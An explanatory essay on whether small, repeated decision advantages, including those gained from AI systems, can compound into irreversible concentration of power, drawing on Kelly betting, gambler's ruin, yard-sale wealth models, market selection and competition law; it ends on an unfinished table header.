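# Can small, reliable decision advantages compound into irreversible concentration of power?

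## What would it mean for small decision advantages to become irreversible power?

A decision edge is a small average advantage per decision over rivals who face the same kind of decision. Traders, insurers, law firms and purchasing departments look for one, and many companies now seek it from artificial intelligence (AI) systems that make or prepare such decisions. Economists, competition lawyers and people who study the risks of AI have asked, in different terms, whether such advantages can grow into lasting control over a market or a whole society.

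A construction company that pays on average 1 percent less than its rivals for steel, cement and labour may still overpay on some contracts. But over a year in which it spends $10 million, it saves about $100,000 compared with a rival that bought the same things. If the rival earns a profit of $500,000 that year, the company earns $600,000, so a 1 percent advantage in costs gives it 20 percent more profit.

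The advantage is an average, so it shows only over many decisions. It is also relative. A 1 percent discount gives a builder no advantage if every other builder in the country gets it too.

### Four steps from an edge to irreversible power

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, states the strong form of the claim. It says that with AI, "advantages compound rather than diminish over time", and that the resulting concentration of power will be nearly impossible to reverse. The second statement requires much more than the first. The thrifty builder would have to go through four steps to become a power that nobody can remove, and any of them can fail even when the earlier ones hold.

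1. A reliable edge. The company really does buy better and will go on doing so next year. The step fails if the good results were luck, or if rivals learn the same methods.
2. Gains that enlarge later stakes. The company puts its savings into more cranes and crews, takes on more work, and so saves 1 percent on a larger sum. The step fails if the owners spend the savings, or if the advantage shrinks as the company buys more.
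3. Dominance of a market. The company keeps outgrowing its rivals until customers or suppliers have nowhere else worth going. New entrants can prevent this, and so can old rivals who grow just as fast for reasons of their own.
4. Power that nobody can undo. The company, or whoever owns it, turns its position into control that survives every serious attempt to end it. A court, an election, a new technology or a hostile state can break this step.

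Many firms have a real advantage and reinvest what it earns, but far fewer dominate a market. Evidence that a firm buys well or grows quickly does not by itself show what effect it has on courts or elections.

Power could also become concentrated in other ways. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's 2025 profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses economic forces alongside the outright seizure of institutions with the help of AI and interference with people's ability to understand what is going on. A general with loyal troops, for example, doesn't need a 1 percent edge to seize power. So a break in the chain would show only that power is unlikely to concentrate in this way.

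### When gains build on themselves

Suppose the builder's owners take the $100,000 out each year and spend it. After ten years they are $1 million ahead of the rival's owners, and after twenty years $2 million. This is an additive payoff. Each gain is a fixed size and does not enlarge the next stake, so their lead grows linearly. If they reinvest the money in the business instead, each year's saving comes from a larger volume of purchases than the last. The gain is then proportional to what the company already holds, which makes it a multiplicative payoff, and it grows exponentially.

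In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) illustrate the difference between additive and multiplicative models of wealth with a millionaire and a person who has no money. In an additive model, both have the same chance of gaining $10,000. In a multiplicative model, both have the same chance of gaining 1 percent of what they have, which is $10,000 for the millionaire and nothing for the other person. They think the multiplicative model is usually closer to how real wealth behaves.

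Reinvestment can also turn a favorable bet into a loss. Suppose a coin toss turns $1 into $1.50 on heads and $0.60 on tails. The average result is a gain of 5 percent. But a player who bets the whole sum each time and gets one head and one tail ends up with 90 cents, and over a long run of tosses will almost certainly lose nearly everything. Fluctuations that would be harmless if payoffs were additive reduce growth when they are multiplicative. Reinvestment therefore helps the owner of an edge only if the edge is steady or the stakes are modest.

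How fast a party gains on its rivals depends on the growth-rate gap, the difference between its growth rate and theirs. If two builders both reinvest and grow at 5 percent a year, both get richer but the ratio of their sizes stays constant. If one grows one percentage point faster, it needs about seventy years to double its size relative to the other, and the gap has to last that whole time.

### What pulls a leader back

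Peters and Gell-Mann's gambler plays alone: the coin pays the same however large the bet, and nobody is watching. Markets differ on both counts.

Capacity is the amount of money or activity an advantage can support before further use destroys it. For example, the builder may pay less because its buyer is good at finding small suppliers with unsold stock. If the company orders ten times as much, it exhausts that stock and starts to bid up the price it pays, so the 1 percent advantage disappears even though the buyer is as talented as ever.

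Rivals erode the company's advantage by imitating it. They notice which suppliers it uses, hire the buyer's assistant, or purchase the same software. The company then no longer buys better than its rivals, even if it still buys better than it did ten years ago.

Mean reversion is the tendency of unusually high or low performance to move back toward the average. It happens even without rivals, because part of any outstanding record is luck, and luck does not carry over. If 1,000 equally skilled buyers each have an even chance of beating the market average in a given year, about 31 of them will beat it five years in a row. They will look like experts, but about half of them will fall below the average in the sixth year. Telling a real advantage from luck takes a lot of data. If prices for similar contracts typically vary by 10 percent around the going rate, it takes about 400 contracts for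 a 1 percent advantage to be two standard errors above zero, the usual rough test.

*Market Power* (Calvani and Farina, 2019), a training module for competition officials, includes an everyday example of market leadership that didn't last. Terry Calvani recalls that in the market for children's electronic games, one firm would lead for a season and vanish the next. It is hard to tell from outside whether the cause was imitation, luck or children's tastes, but the firm lost its lead either way.

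### Market share, market power and political power

Market share is the fraction of sales, or of purchases, that one company accounts for. Market power is the ability to set terms. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which cover the EU's ban on the abuse of dominant positions, define it as the ability to keep prices profitably above the competitive level for a period of time, or to keep output, quality or innovation below that level. Market power comes in degrees, but EU law treats dominance as a threshold, which a company meets if it is strong enough to behave "to an appreciable extent independently" of its competitors and customers.

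Buyers as well as sellers can dominate a market, which complicates the builder's story. A company might pay 1 percent less because it chooses its suppliers well, which is a decision edge, or because its suppliers have nobody else to sell to, which is market power. Its accounts would look the same in either case. As the company grows, the source of its discount can shift from skill to size, and smaller rivals cannot copy a discount that comes from size.

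Calvani says it is a very common mistake to confuse market share with market power. If a hurricane shuts three of four competing refineries for a week, the fourth may have every customer in the region, but it would still be wrong to call it dominant. Dominance depends on whether other firms could enter the market. His co-presenter Elizabeth Farina, a former head of the Brazilian competition authority, asks whether entry would be likely, soon enough, and large enough to matter. For example, a newcomer that can make 500 repair kits a year would not threaten existing firms in a market for 100,000.

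Officials still use market share as a first indication. The European Commission treats a share of 50 percent or more, held over a sustained period, as evidence of dominance in itself except in unusual cases, and considers dominance generally unlikely below 40 percent. American courts have required higher shares. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, withdrawn in 2009 but still useful as a collection of case law, quotes Judge Learned Hand's remark that 90 percent of a market is enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64 percent doubtful, and 33 percent certainly not enough. In *Market Definition, Market Power* (2015), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow rejects the whole practice and calls share thresholds "incoherent as a matter of empirics and policy". He has a point for the present question, because even a very high share gives a company little control over price if small competitors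 can quickly raise their output.

Neither legal system forbids a company from becoming dominant through skill. A builder that came to dominate its market only through better purchasing would not have broken competition law by doing so. The law applies to what the company does to keep rivals out.

Political power, unlike market power, is the ability to make decisions that bind other people, through laws, taxes and ultimately force. A monopolist in carburettor repair kits, the product in Calvani and Farina's worked example, can set the price of those kits but control little else. According to Hadshar, no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent. A firm can dominate its market completely and still be small compared with a mid-sized state. Hadshar worries about a much greater concentration of power, in which a handful of people make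 all the important decisions about the future.

### What "irreversible" requires

Power concentration is irreversible when a small group holds control that no rival, court, electorate or state can realistically undo. This definition is demanding because all of them must remain unable to do so. If voters can still undo that control, the group's power is strong but reversible, even if rivals, courts and states cannot challenge it.

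Competition lawyers look for durable market power, which is a much weaker condition than irreversible power. One American appeals court described monopoly power as the ability to keep prices well above the competitive level for a significant period without new entry or expansion eroding it. Farina mentions two years as a useful horizon for judging whether new competitors would arrive in time to protect customers. These standards are sensible for deciding when to open a case, but a company could meet them for fifty years and then lose its market power to a better product. In the extreme case of a fast-moving industry, according to a source quoted in the Justice Department's report, the structure of a market may be "a series of temporary monopolies".

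Another reason long tenure is weak evidence of irreversibility is that the position may never have been seriously challenged, or may depend on a patent, a founder or a friendly government that could disappear. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill gives the example of castles, which favored defenders until attackers found new weapons. He also says rulers have so far failed to keep power permanently because they die, cannot fix their successors' values, and face interference from outsiders.

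Researchers disagree about how to define lock-in. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes it as a strict form of path dependency in which a past choice leaves the alternatives effectively out of reach. MacAskill finds definitions of that type too narrow because they exclude rulers who could change course but never will. He prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman: a feature of society becomes locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and is much less uncertain afterwards. Under this definition, lock-in is a matter of degree. The choice of definition matters in practice because a parliament might, for example, keep every legal power to break up a company that the country depends on so heavily that no government would dare to do it. Under the strict definition, the country still has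 a way out, but the definition should include the word "realistic" because no government would take it.

MacAskill gives another reason to take even short periods of control seriously. Leaders who are secure for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The payoff is again multiplicative, but in time in power rather than money. This is an argument about what could happen, and it has no completed example. *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, counts the idea of very long lock-in among the weakest parts of the blog's own case that this century could shape the very long-run future.

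The four steps are not independent, however. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, notes that some of the developments that would concentrate power would also help its holders entrench their views. AI surveillance is the obvious candidate. Multiplying four small probabilities together could therefore make the risk look smaller than it is.

### Why AI raises the question

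Human skill is hard to spread. A gifted buyer can negotiate perhaps a few hundred contracts a year, and much of the edge goes with her when she retires or changes employer. The owner of an AI model can copy it and run the copies on millions of similar decisions at once. A builder needs 400 contracts to find out whether its edge is real, and a model might get through that many in a morning. The owner also needs fewer people. Hadshar points out that Amazon takes 1.5 million people to run, and that anyone who relies on a large human workforce has to persuade it that the work is at least acceptable. But a model with a blind spot will make the same mistake a million times, and a rival who finds the mistake can exploit it at the same scale.

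Copying also makes it easy to sell the model to everybody. If every builder rents the same purchasing system, none has an edge in buying. 80,000 Hours lists wide access to good models among the forces that could even out differences between people. It also notes in the same profile that companies already use some models without releasing them to the public, and that access to the best ones could become very limited if they grow more dangerous or the market grows less competitive.

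Selling an AI system to everyone may still concentrate power. Builders who all depend on the same system lose their edges over each other, but its supplier may gain market power over all of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes a version of this in which people need AI systems controlled by a handful of corporations to take part in society. How much power the supplier would have depends on whether the builders can switch to another supplier. An owner deciding whether to keep a model private has to weigh the fees from selling it against the profit from using it alone, and the answer may change with each new model.

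## How much does a small edge yield when decisions are repeated?

A simple example is a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time and a player who bets on heads at even money, so that each win pays exactly what she staked. On average, she wins 51 of every hundred tosses and loses 49, a decision edge of 2 percent of the stake per bet. Real decisions are messier, but because nobody can copy this edge or compete it away, the example isolates the effect of repetition.

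### Fixed stakes

If she stakes $1 on every toss, her wins and losses simply add up. After 100 tosses she is $2 ahead on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely results vary around the average) of $10, so luck affects her result much more than her edge does. She has about a 54 percent chance of being ahead, an 8 percent chance of being level and a 38 percent chance of having lost money.

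After 10,000 tosses her average gain is $200, the standard deviation is about $100, and her chance of being ahead is about 98 percent. The average gain has grown a hundredfold but the standard deviation only tenfold, because good and bad luck partly cancel, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of bets. Repetition has made a profit nearly certain, but it is still small, averaging $200 on $10,000 in total bets.

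It takes many bets to tell a good player from a slightly better one. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, compares a player with an edge of 1.0 percent to one with an edge of 1.1 percent. The better player needs two million one-unit bets to have an 84 percent chance of having won more. Rivals who judge each other by results could therefore go a very long time without knowing who is more skilled.

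Investors have a formula for the trade-off between skill and repetition. Richard Grinold published it in 1989 as the fundamental law of active management, and Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, gives its original form:

IR = IC × √BR

IC, the information coefficient, measures skill per decision as the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. BR, the breadth, is the number of independent decisions in a year. IR, the information ratio, is the return above a benchmark divided by the variability of that extra return, so it measures how reliably skill turns into profit. The coin player has an IC of 0.02, which gives her an IR of 2 with 10,000 tosses a year and 0.2 with 100. Someone limited to 100 tosses would have to win about 60 percent of them to reach an IR of 2.

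Under this law, making more decisions helps only if skill doesn't fall too far as a result. *Quant 4.0* (2023), a paper on automated investing, points out that breadth and skill are usually linked. A trader who acts on weaker signals makes more bets, but the average bet is worse. If the coin player adds 10,000 tosses of a fair coin to her year, her average gain stays at $200 while the standard deviation rises to $141, so her information ratio falls from 2 to 1.4.

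### Decisions that share a mistake

Breadth counts only independent decisions, and real decisions often share a cause. A builder who buys steel on 10,000 occasions because of one forecast that prices will rise has in effect made one bet. Even a weak link does a lot of damage. If N equal bets all have the same correlation ρ with one another, they are only as reliable as this number of independent ones:

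N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.01 between tosses, 10,000 tosses are equivalent to only 99 independent ones. The player's average gain is still $200, but the standard deviation rises to about $1,000, and her chance of being ahead falls from 98 percent to 58 percent. Further tosses hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 100.

Menchero finds a similar drop in a model of a stock portfolio. With 2,500 stocks that move independently, the square root of breadth is 50. Adding one common factor, with a volatility 5 percent as large as that of each stock's own movements, brings the figure below 20, equivalent to fewer than 400 independent bets. Menchero also describes a limit that Ding and Martin derived in 2015. If an investor's skill varies from one period to the next, the information ratio cannot exceed the average IC divided by the standard deviation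 of the IC, however many stocks there are. For an investor whose IC has an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the limit is 1.

The number of independent decisions, or breadth, is hard to know in advance. The CFA Institute's *Analysis of Active Portfolio Management*, from its 2026 curriculum for investment professionals, lists the definition of breadth among the law's limitations, along with uncertainty about the investor's skill. Both limitations also apply when copies of the same software make 10,000 decisions, because the decisions may not be independent and the software's skill may be uncertain.

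### How much to stake

A player who reinvests her winnings must decide what share of her money to risk on each toss. Staking all of it gives the highest average result, but she loses everything the first time the coin lands tails. Staking only a cent is safe but earns her almost nothing.

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, found the best stake between these extremes. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, imagined a gambler who gets the results of baseball games over a noisy private wire while he can still bet on them. If the gambler stakes a fraction f of his money each time, every win multiplies it by 1 + f and every loss by 1 − f. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. For a probability p of winning and q of losing, the average growth per bet is

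g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f)

Growth is fastest where the slope of this curve is zero:

p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f) = 0, which gives f = p − q

This is the Kelly criterion for even-money bets. For the 51 percent coin, p − q is 0.02, so the player should stake 2 percent of her current money on each bet. Her money then grows by about 0.02 percent per bet and doubles about every 3,500 bets. Thorp works through this coin with stakes of 1, 2 and 3 percent, and the same formulas give the results for larger stakes.

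| Stake, as a share of wealth | Growth per bet | Typical result of 10,000 bets, starting with $100 | Chance of being behind after 10,000 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00015 | $448 | 7% |
| 2% | 0.00020 | $739 | 16% |
| 3% | 0.00015 | $448 | 31% |
| 4% | about 0 | $100 | 50% |
| 10% | −0.0030 | almost nothing | over 99% |

A player who stakes more than about 4 percent of their money on each toss, twice the best stake, will lose money in the long run on the same favorable coin, for the same reason as with the coin that turned $1 into $1.50 or $0.60. At a 10 percent stake, the player's money typically halves every 230 tosses. The average across all possible sequences of tosses still rises by 0.2 percent with each toss, but a tiny number of extremely lucky sequences account for nearly all of that average.

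Even the best stake carries a high risk of large losses along the way. By Thorp's calculation, a player who follows Kelly's rule has about a 50 percent chance of her money falling to half its starting value at some point, and a 10 percent chance of it falling to a tenth. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2017), a study of how people bet on a 60 percent coin, notes that the rule suits someone more tolerant of risk than most people are. A common remedy, described in *Why Markets are Inefficient* (2018), is to stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. On the 51 percent coin, staking half the Kelly amount keeps three quarters of the growth and cuts the chance of ever losing half the starting money to about 12 percent.

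The player also has to know her edge. W. T. Ziemba of the University of British Columbia warns that Kelly betting is very sensitive to errors in the estimated average return. If the coin player believes she wins 53 percent of the time but actually wins 51 percent, she will stake 6 percent of her money on each toss and slowly go broke. She needs about 2,500 tosses before the gap between 53 and 51 percent equals two standard errors, and by then she has typically lost more than three quarters of her money.

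*On Pareto theory of circulation of elites* (2014) applies this point to power. It argues that most players stake more than the critical amount because of what Keynes called animal spirits, so even those with a real advantage are almost sure to be ruined, and new elites replace the old. If that were right, those who gained dominance through a decision edge would usually lose it by betting too much. But Keynes's phrase is weak evidence of how much people actually stake, and a cautious institution can adopt a rule to bet less.

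Kelly's main result was that the fastest possible growth rate of a gambler's money equals the rate at which he receives information. At fair odds, each doubling takes one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The 51 percent coin gives its player about 0.0003 bits per toss, which is why doubling takes so long. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies a similar limit to Grinold's law. The information an investor can extract per bet with a given amount of computation limits the skill the investor can sustain. Any skill above that limit in past data comes from fitting noise and has an expected value of zero in future trading.

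Growth rises roughly with the square of the edge, so a 52 percent coin, with twice the edge of a 51 percent coin, grows the player's money four times as fast. At 100 bets a year, the 51 percent player earns about 2 percent a year and doubles her money in 35 years. At 10,000 bets a year, she doubles it in about 18 weeks. She could place some of these bets at the same time, but Lv and Meister (2009), in *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Processes*, note that an investor must commit less in total when investments are positively correlated.

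None of this applies to someone who cannot reinvest. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but does not let him reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return.

### Running out of money

A player who stakes a fixed fraction of her wealth never quite reaches zero. With fixed stakes she can go broke before her edge has had time to work. Suppose she has a units of money and her opponent has b. They bet one unit per toss and stop when one of them has everything. Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, derives her chance of winning it all:

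P = (1 − (q/p)^a) / (1 − (q/p)^(a + b))

The proof starts from the first toss, which wins or loses her one unit. Her chance of final victory is therefore p times her chance with one more unit plus q times her chance with one fewer. This implies that each additional unit raises her chance by q/p times as much as the previous unit did. Adding up these increases gives the formula.

For the 51 percent coin, q/p is about 0.961. If both players start with 100 units, the player with the edge wins everything about 98 percent of the time, after an average of about 4,800 tosses. If they start with 10 units each, her chance is only about 60 percent, and the game typically ends within about a hundred tosses.

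If she starts with 10 units and her opponent with 1,000, her chance drops to 33 percent. The worse player ends up with everything two times out of three because he can survive a long losing streak and she can't. Making him even richer changes almost nothing. Against an opponent with infinite wealth, her chance of never going broke is 1 − (q/p)^a, which is also about 33 percent. A bigger reserve of her own would help. With 75 units, she would have about a 95 percent chance of never going broke, no matter how rich her opponent was.

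Sigman applies the same formula to an insurer that earns $1 a day and on some days pays a $2 claim. If claims arrive on 49 percent of days, the insurer makes money on average, but it still has a 67 percent chance of eventually failing if it starts with $10 in reserve. Starting with $100 reduces that chance to about 2 percent.

The size of the bets matters for the same reason. If two players with 100 units each bet 10 units at a time, their odds are the same as in the contest with ten stakes each, and the better player's chance of winning falls from 98 percent to 60 percent. She should therefore prefer many small bets, and her opponent a few big ones. A contractor with a slight edge in bidding would rather compete for a thousand small jobs than for one airport. A newcomer with better judgment can easily fail against a large, mediocre incumbent, while a large incumbent that also has better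 judgment almost never loses.

### From a growth-rate gap to a share of the total

Outgrowing a whole economy is different from taking every unit from one opponent, because the others may be getting richer too. The party's share therefore depends on the gap between its growth rate and theirs. Suppose it starts with 1 percent of the total. To reach half, it must grow by a factor 99 times as large as the rest's. With a constant gap of g per year, this takes ln(99)/g years, or about 4.6/g.

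| Growth-rate gap per year | Years from 1% to half | Years from 10% to half | Years from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 230 | 110 | 340 |
| 10 percentage points | 46 | 22 | 68 |
| 50 percentage points | 9 | 4 | 14 |

These rates compound continuously, so a gap of 50 percentage points multiplies the party's size relative to the rest by about 1.65 each year. If the gap widened as the party grew, all the times would be shorter.

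If everyone else's holdings stay constant, the coin player who makes 100 bets a year at the best stake fits the first row. Starting with 1 percent of the total, she needs 230 years to reach half. With 1,000 bets a year she needs 23 years, and with 10,000 she needs a little over two.

A party's rise would be hard to notice for much of the climb. At a 10-point gap, a party that starts with a 1 percent share still has under 3 percent after ten years. It takes 24 years to reach 10 percent, and then only 22 more to reach half.

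### What has to stay true

These results depend on an edge that lasts, on stakes that can grow without limit, and on opponents who keep playing.

Even modest decay in the party's edge is enough to stop its share from growing. Suppose the 10-point gap halves every five years as rivals learn. The party's size relative to the rest then only about doubles, however long the process runs, and its share levels off at 2 percent. For the party to get from 1 percent to half, a gap that starts at 10 points must take at least 32 years to halve, and one that starts at 50 points must take more than six.

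Large bets can also shrink the edge by worsening the odds. In Thorp's derivation, the player bets against an infinitely wealthy opponent who accepts any stake at the same odds. Kelly knew that in real betting markets, when an outcome pays too well, gamblers bet more on it and so lower its odds. He thought the stock market probably had the same feedback. The coin player's edge is so small that it disappears if her own bets lower the payout on a winning dollar from $1.00 to 96 cents.

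The gambler's ruin problem assumes that the worse player keeps betting until he has nothing left, but a real player can leave, demand better terms or refuse to deal with the winner. In 1994 Thorp tested a sports-betting system with a bankroll of $50,000 and an edge of about 6 percent per bet, placing the bets through someone whom other bettors would take for a novice. The system made $123,000 over 101 days of betting. Toward the end of the test, one of the casinos, Little Caesar's, went out of business, and Thorp suspects that its losses to his team contributed.

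## In which economic models does one party end up with everything?

In the yard-sale model, a simple model used by physicists who study inequality, nobody has an edge, but one person can still end up with all the wealth through luck alone. In economics, the market selection hypothesis says that the trader with the most accurate beliefs gradually takes the other traders' wealth.

### The yard-sale model

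The physicist Anirban Chakraborti proposed the model in 2002. Its name comes from the sales at which households get rid of things they no longer want. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, give these rules:

1. Two people meet at random.
2. They stake a fixed fraction of the poorer one's wealth, for example 20 percent.
3. A fair coin decides who wins the stake.
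4. Another random pair meets, and the process continues without end.

The stake represents a mistake in a trade. If two people swap things of equal value, neither gets richer, but if one overpays, the other gains the difference. Because the coin is fair, nobody is better than anyone else at avoiding mistakes.

Wealth concentrates in models that base the stake on the poorer person's wealth. In an older model, the loser instead paid a fraction of their own wealth, and wealth settled into a stable distribution. The older rule is less realistic. As *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) points out, no profit-seeking person would accept such terms from someone poorer, because they could lose far more than they could win.

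Suppose Ann has $100 and keeps trading with Bob, who has $10,000. In each trade, she wins or loses 20 percent of what she has. A win followed by a loss takes her to $120 and then $96, while a loss followed by a win takes her to $80 and then $96. Either way, Bob gains $4. After 50 wins and 50 losses, Ann has $13 left. Bob's first stake was only 0.2 percent of his wealth, so he could lose many times in a row without much harm.

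The game is still fair on average. Two tosses leave Ann with $144, $96, $96 or $64, all equally likely, and the average is $100. But she loses money in three of the four cases, for the same reason as the player whose coin turned $1 into $1.50 or $0.60.

Boghosian, Johnson and Marcq proved in 2015 that the Gini coefficient never falls in this model and tends to 1. The coefficient measures inequality, from 0 if everyone has the same wealth to 1 if one person has everything. *Yard-Sale exchange on networks* (Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel, 2012) describes how this happens. The poorest go broke first. People in the middle gain from those below them for a while, then lose everything to those above. The second-richest person gains for the longest before losing everything to the richest, so growth in that person's fortune doesn't mean that concentration has stopped.

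They also calculate how often the poorer person must win to prevent this outcome. If f is the fraction staked, the minimum is

p* = ln(1 − f) / (ln(1 − f) − ln(1 + f))

The break-even win rate is 52.5 percent for a 10 percent stake and 55 percent for a 20 percent stake. A poor person who wins 52 percent of the time at 10 percent stakes therefore loses nearly everything despite having a real decision edge. A gambler who stakes twice what the Kelly criterion recommends faces the same limit, but here the model's rules set the stake.

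The size of the stake also determines how fast wealth concentrates. With a fair coin, someone who always trades with richer people typically loses half their wealth in about 34 tosses at 20 percent stakes, and in about 14,000 tosses at 1 percent stakes.

### An advantage for the rich, and a tax

Boghosian and his co-authors add two forces to the model. One is wealth-attained advantage, which biases the coin toward the richer person in proportion to the difference in wealth. *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (Polk and Boghosian, 2020) gives the example of mortgages, on which rich people pay lower interest rates than poor people. This advantage differs from a decision edge because it comes from having money, and anyone else with the same money would have it too.

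The other force is a flat tax on wealth, and the government divides the revenue equally among everyone. If average wealth is $100,000 and the tax is 2 percent a year, a person with $1 million pays $20,000 and gets $2,000 back. A person with $10,000 pays $200 and also gets $2,000.

Let τ be the tax rate and ζ the strength of the wealth-attained advantage, both per year. The critical point is where the two are equal. If ζ is no greater than τ, nobody holds a noticeable share of a large economy's wealth. If ζ is greater, a single oligarch ends up with this share:

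1 − τ/ζ

An advantage 25 percent stronger than the tax gives the oligarch 20 percent of all wealth. An advantage twice as strong as the tax gives 50 percent, and one ten times as strong gives 90 percent. If the rich have no advantage, even a very small tax prevents an oligarchy.

The result depends on how the advantage works. In 2007 Cristian Moukarzel and colleagues gave the richer person a fixed advantage, however small the difference in wealth. At the critical point, their model economy jumps from having no oligarch to having one who owns everything.

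In Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, the oligarch's share c changes over time according to this equation:

dc/dt = c[ζ(1 − c) − τ]

With no tax, this equation describes a party whose growth-rate gap is constant at ζ. The tax slows the oligarch's rise and limits the share of wealth the oligarch can reach. If ζ is 10 percent a year and there is no tax, an oligarch who starts with 1 percent of all wealth reaches a quarter in 35 years and later passes half. With a 5 percent tax, reaching a quarter takes 78 years, and the share never reaches half.

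If a government raises the tax above ζ, the oligarch's share shrinks toward zero, however large it was, so oligarchy in this model is reversible as long as somebody can still raise the tax. But the model leaves out politics, so the oligarch cannot use their wealth to keep taxes low.

### Trading only with neighbours

In the basic model, anyone can trade with anyone. Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel instead placed several hundred agents on rings, grids and random networks, where each could trade only with its neighbours. The winning rate that the poorer side needs to stop wealth concentrating stayed the same on every network, but below that rate one agent usually no longer ended up with everything. Many agents became locally rich while their neighbours were left with almost nothing to stake, so trade stopped.

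The more trading partners each agent has, the fewer winners there are. On a ring, where each agent has two neighbours, about 40 percent of agents end up locally rich. In a random network where each has 100 neighbours, about 2 percent do. If everyone can trade with everyone, only one winner remains. In this model, a technology that connects separate local markets turns many local fortunes into fewer, larger ones.

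*Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (Vazquez Von Bibow and Perotti, 2025) finds the same local pattern after adding the tax and the wealth-attained advantage. It also cites a result by Börgers and Greengard that in a broad class of such networks, two wealthy agents cannot be neighbours in the long run.

### The market selection hypothesis

According to the market selection hypothesis, traders with more accurate beliefs absorb the wealth of the rest, and prices come to reflect those more accurate beliefs. Economists often credit the idea to Milton Friedman. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) calls that attribution mistaken and describes the hypothesis as an old argument of the Chicago School of economics.

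The main example is a market in which one of two events, A or B, happens in each round. Traders can buy tickets on either event, which pay $1 if that event happens. Every trader saves the same share of her wealth and divides those savings between the two kinds of ticket in proportion to the probabilities she assigns to A and B. The price of a ticket is the average probability that traders assign to its event, weighted by their wealth.

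Suppose the true chance of A is 51 percent. Ann believes this, while Bob thinks it is 50 percent. Each time A happens, Ann's wealth relative to Bob's is multiplied by 51/50. Each time B happens, it is multiplied by 49/50. The average growth in the logarithm of this ratio is

0.51 ln(51/50) + 0.49 ln(49/50) ≈ 0.0002

This is also the best growth rate a player can get from a 51 percent coin. If Ann and Bob start out equal, she typically has 90 percent of their combined wealth after about 11,000 rounds, and her share tends to 100 percent in the long run.

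Even if nobody knows the true probability, the trader whose beliefs are closest to it ends up with all the wealth, and prices settle at her slightly wrong estimate. Shares of wealth change by the same arithmetic that Bayes's rule uses to update probabilities.

### What market selection requires

The result needs complete markets, in which people can bet on every event that matters to them. According to *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006), only beliefs and patience determine who survives in such markets. If some bets are unavailable, attitudes to risk can matter too, and the hypothesis fails. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) largely confirms the hypothesis for complete markets in which investors differ in their beliefs and learn over time.

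Traders must also save equally. Blume and Easley's *The Market Organism* gives each trader a survival index, which equals the logarithm of her patience minus the error in her beliefs. If a trader's index is lower than someone else's, her share of the wealth eventually shrinks toward zero. A tiny difference in saving can therefore outweigh a small edge in forecasting. If Ann forecasts slightly better than Bob but reinvests 95.00 percent of her wealth each round while he reinvests 95.02 percent, Bob can still win in the long run.

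Nobody new may enter, and the traders must live forever. The economy's total resources must also stay within limits, or at least not grow too fast.

One party can end up with everything only if the others can lose everything, including their future income. A trader in this model can have a steady income and still end up with nothing because she has already promised all of it to others. Borrowing limits can prevent this by restricting how much people can stake. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to judge when such restrictions are worth having in markets where people disagree.

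Trading costs can also change who survives. In *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026), whether less rational traders persist depends on how they and more rational traders affect each other's returns, and on the difference in the frictions the two groups face.

Accurate traders may also fail together because they share a mistake. In *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015), all rational players reach the same conclusion and hold the same well-diversified portfolio, so one unforeseen change can ruin them all. Irrational players each put everything into one randomly chosen asset. Most do worse, but some survive every shock.

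### When new people enter

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) keeps the assumptions of complete markets and equal patience but lets people die. Everyone receives the same income and bets each week on a public signal, such as whether a journalist will write an optimistic column. The chance of an optimistic column equals the average opinion. People adjust their opinions after each result and gradually forget old results. When someone dies, a newcomer with a random opinion and no savings takes their place.

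One simulation covered 300 years and a million people with a life expectancy of about 50 years. Nobody took over the economy, but wealth became about as unequal as in many real countries, with a Gini coefficient of 0.7. The median person's total wealth was 39 percent of the value of a newcomer's future income. The richest one in a thousand each had about 50 times the value of a newcomer's future income or more.

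The richest people in the simulation were those whose bold bets had paid off, and they had the most influence on prices. Much of the time, the market's estimate was within 1 percent of the true probability, but at times it was off by more than 15 percent. People with more accurate beliefs would have profited eventually, but they died before that happened.

An edge that compounds slowly takes more than a lifetime to produce a large gap in wealth. If Ann made one bet a week against Bob for 50 years, her wealth relative to his would typically grow by only 68 percent. Death and the entry of newcomers protect much less against an edge that its owner can use thousands of times a year, or against a company that outlives its founders.

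The model is also a weak test of lasting skill, because everyone in it learns by the same rule. Bouchaud and Farmer show that luck can make people rich where nobody has a durable edge, but not that a durable edge would fail.

| Model | Who has an edge | Role of luck | Redistribution | Entry | Outcome |
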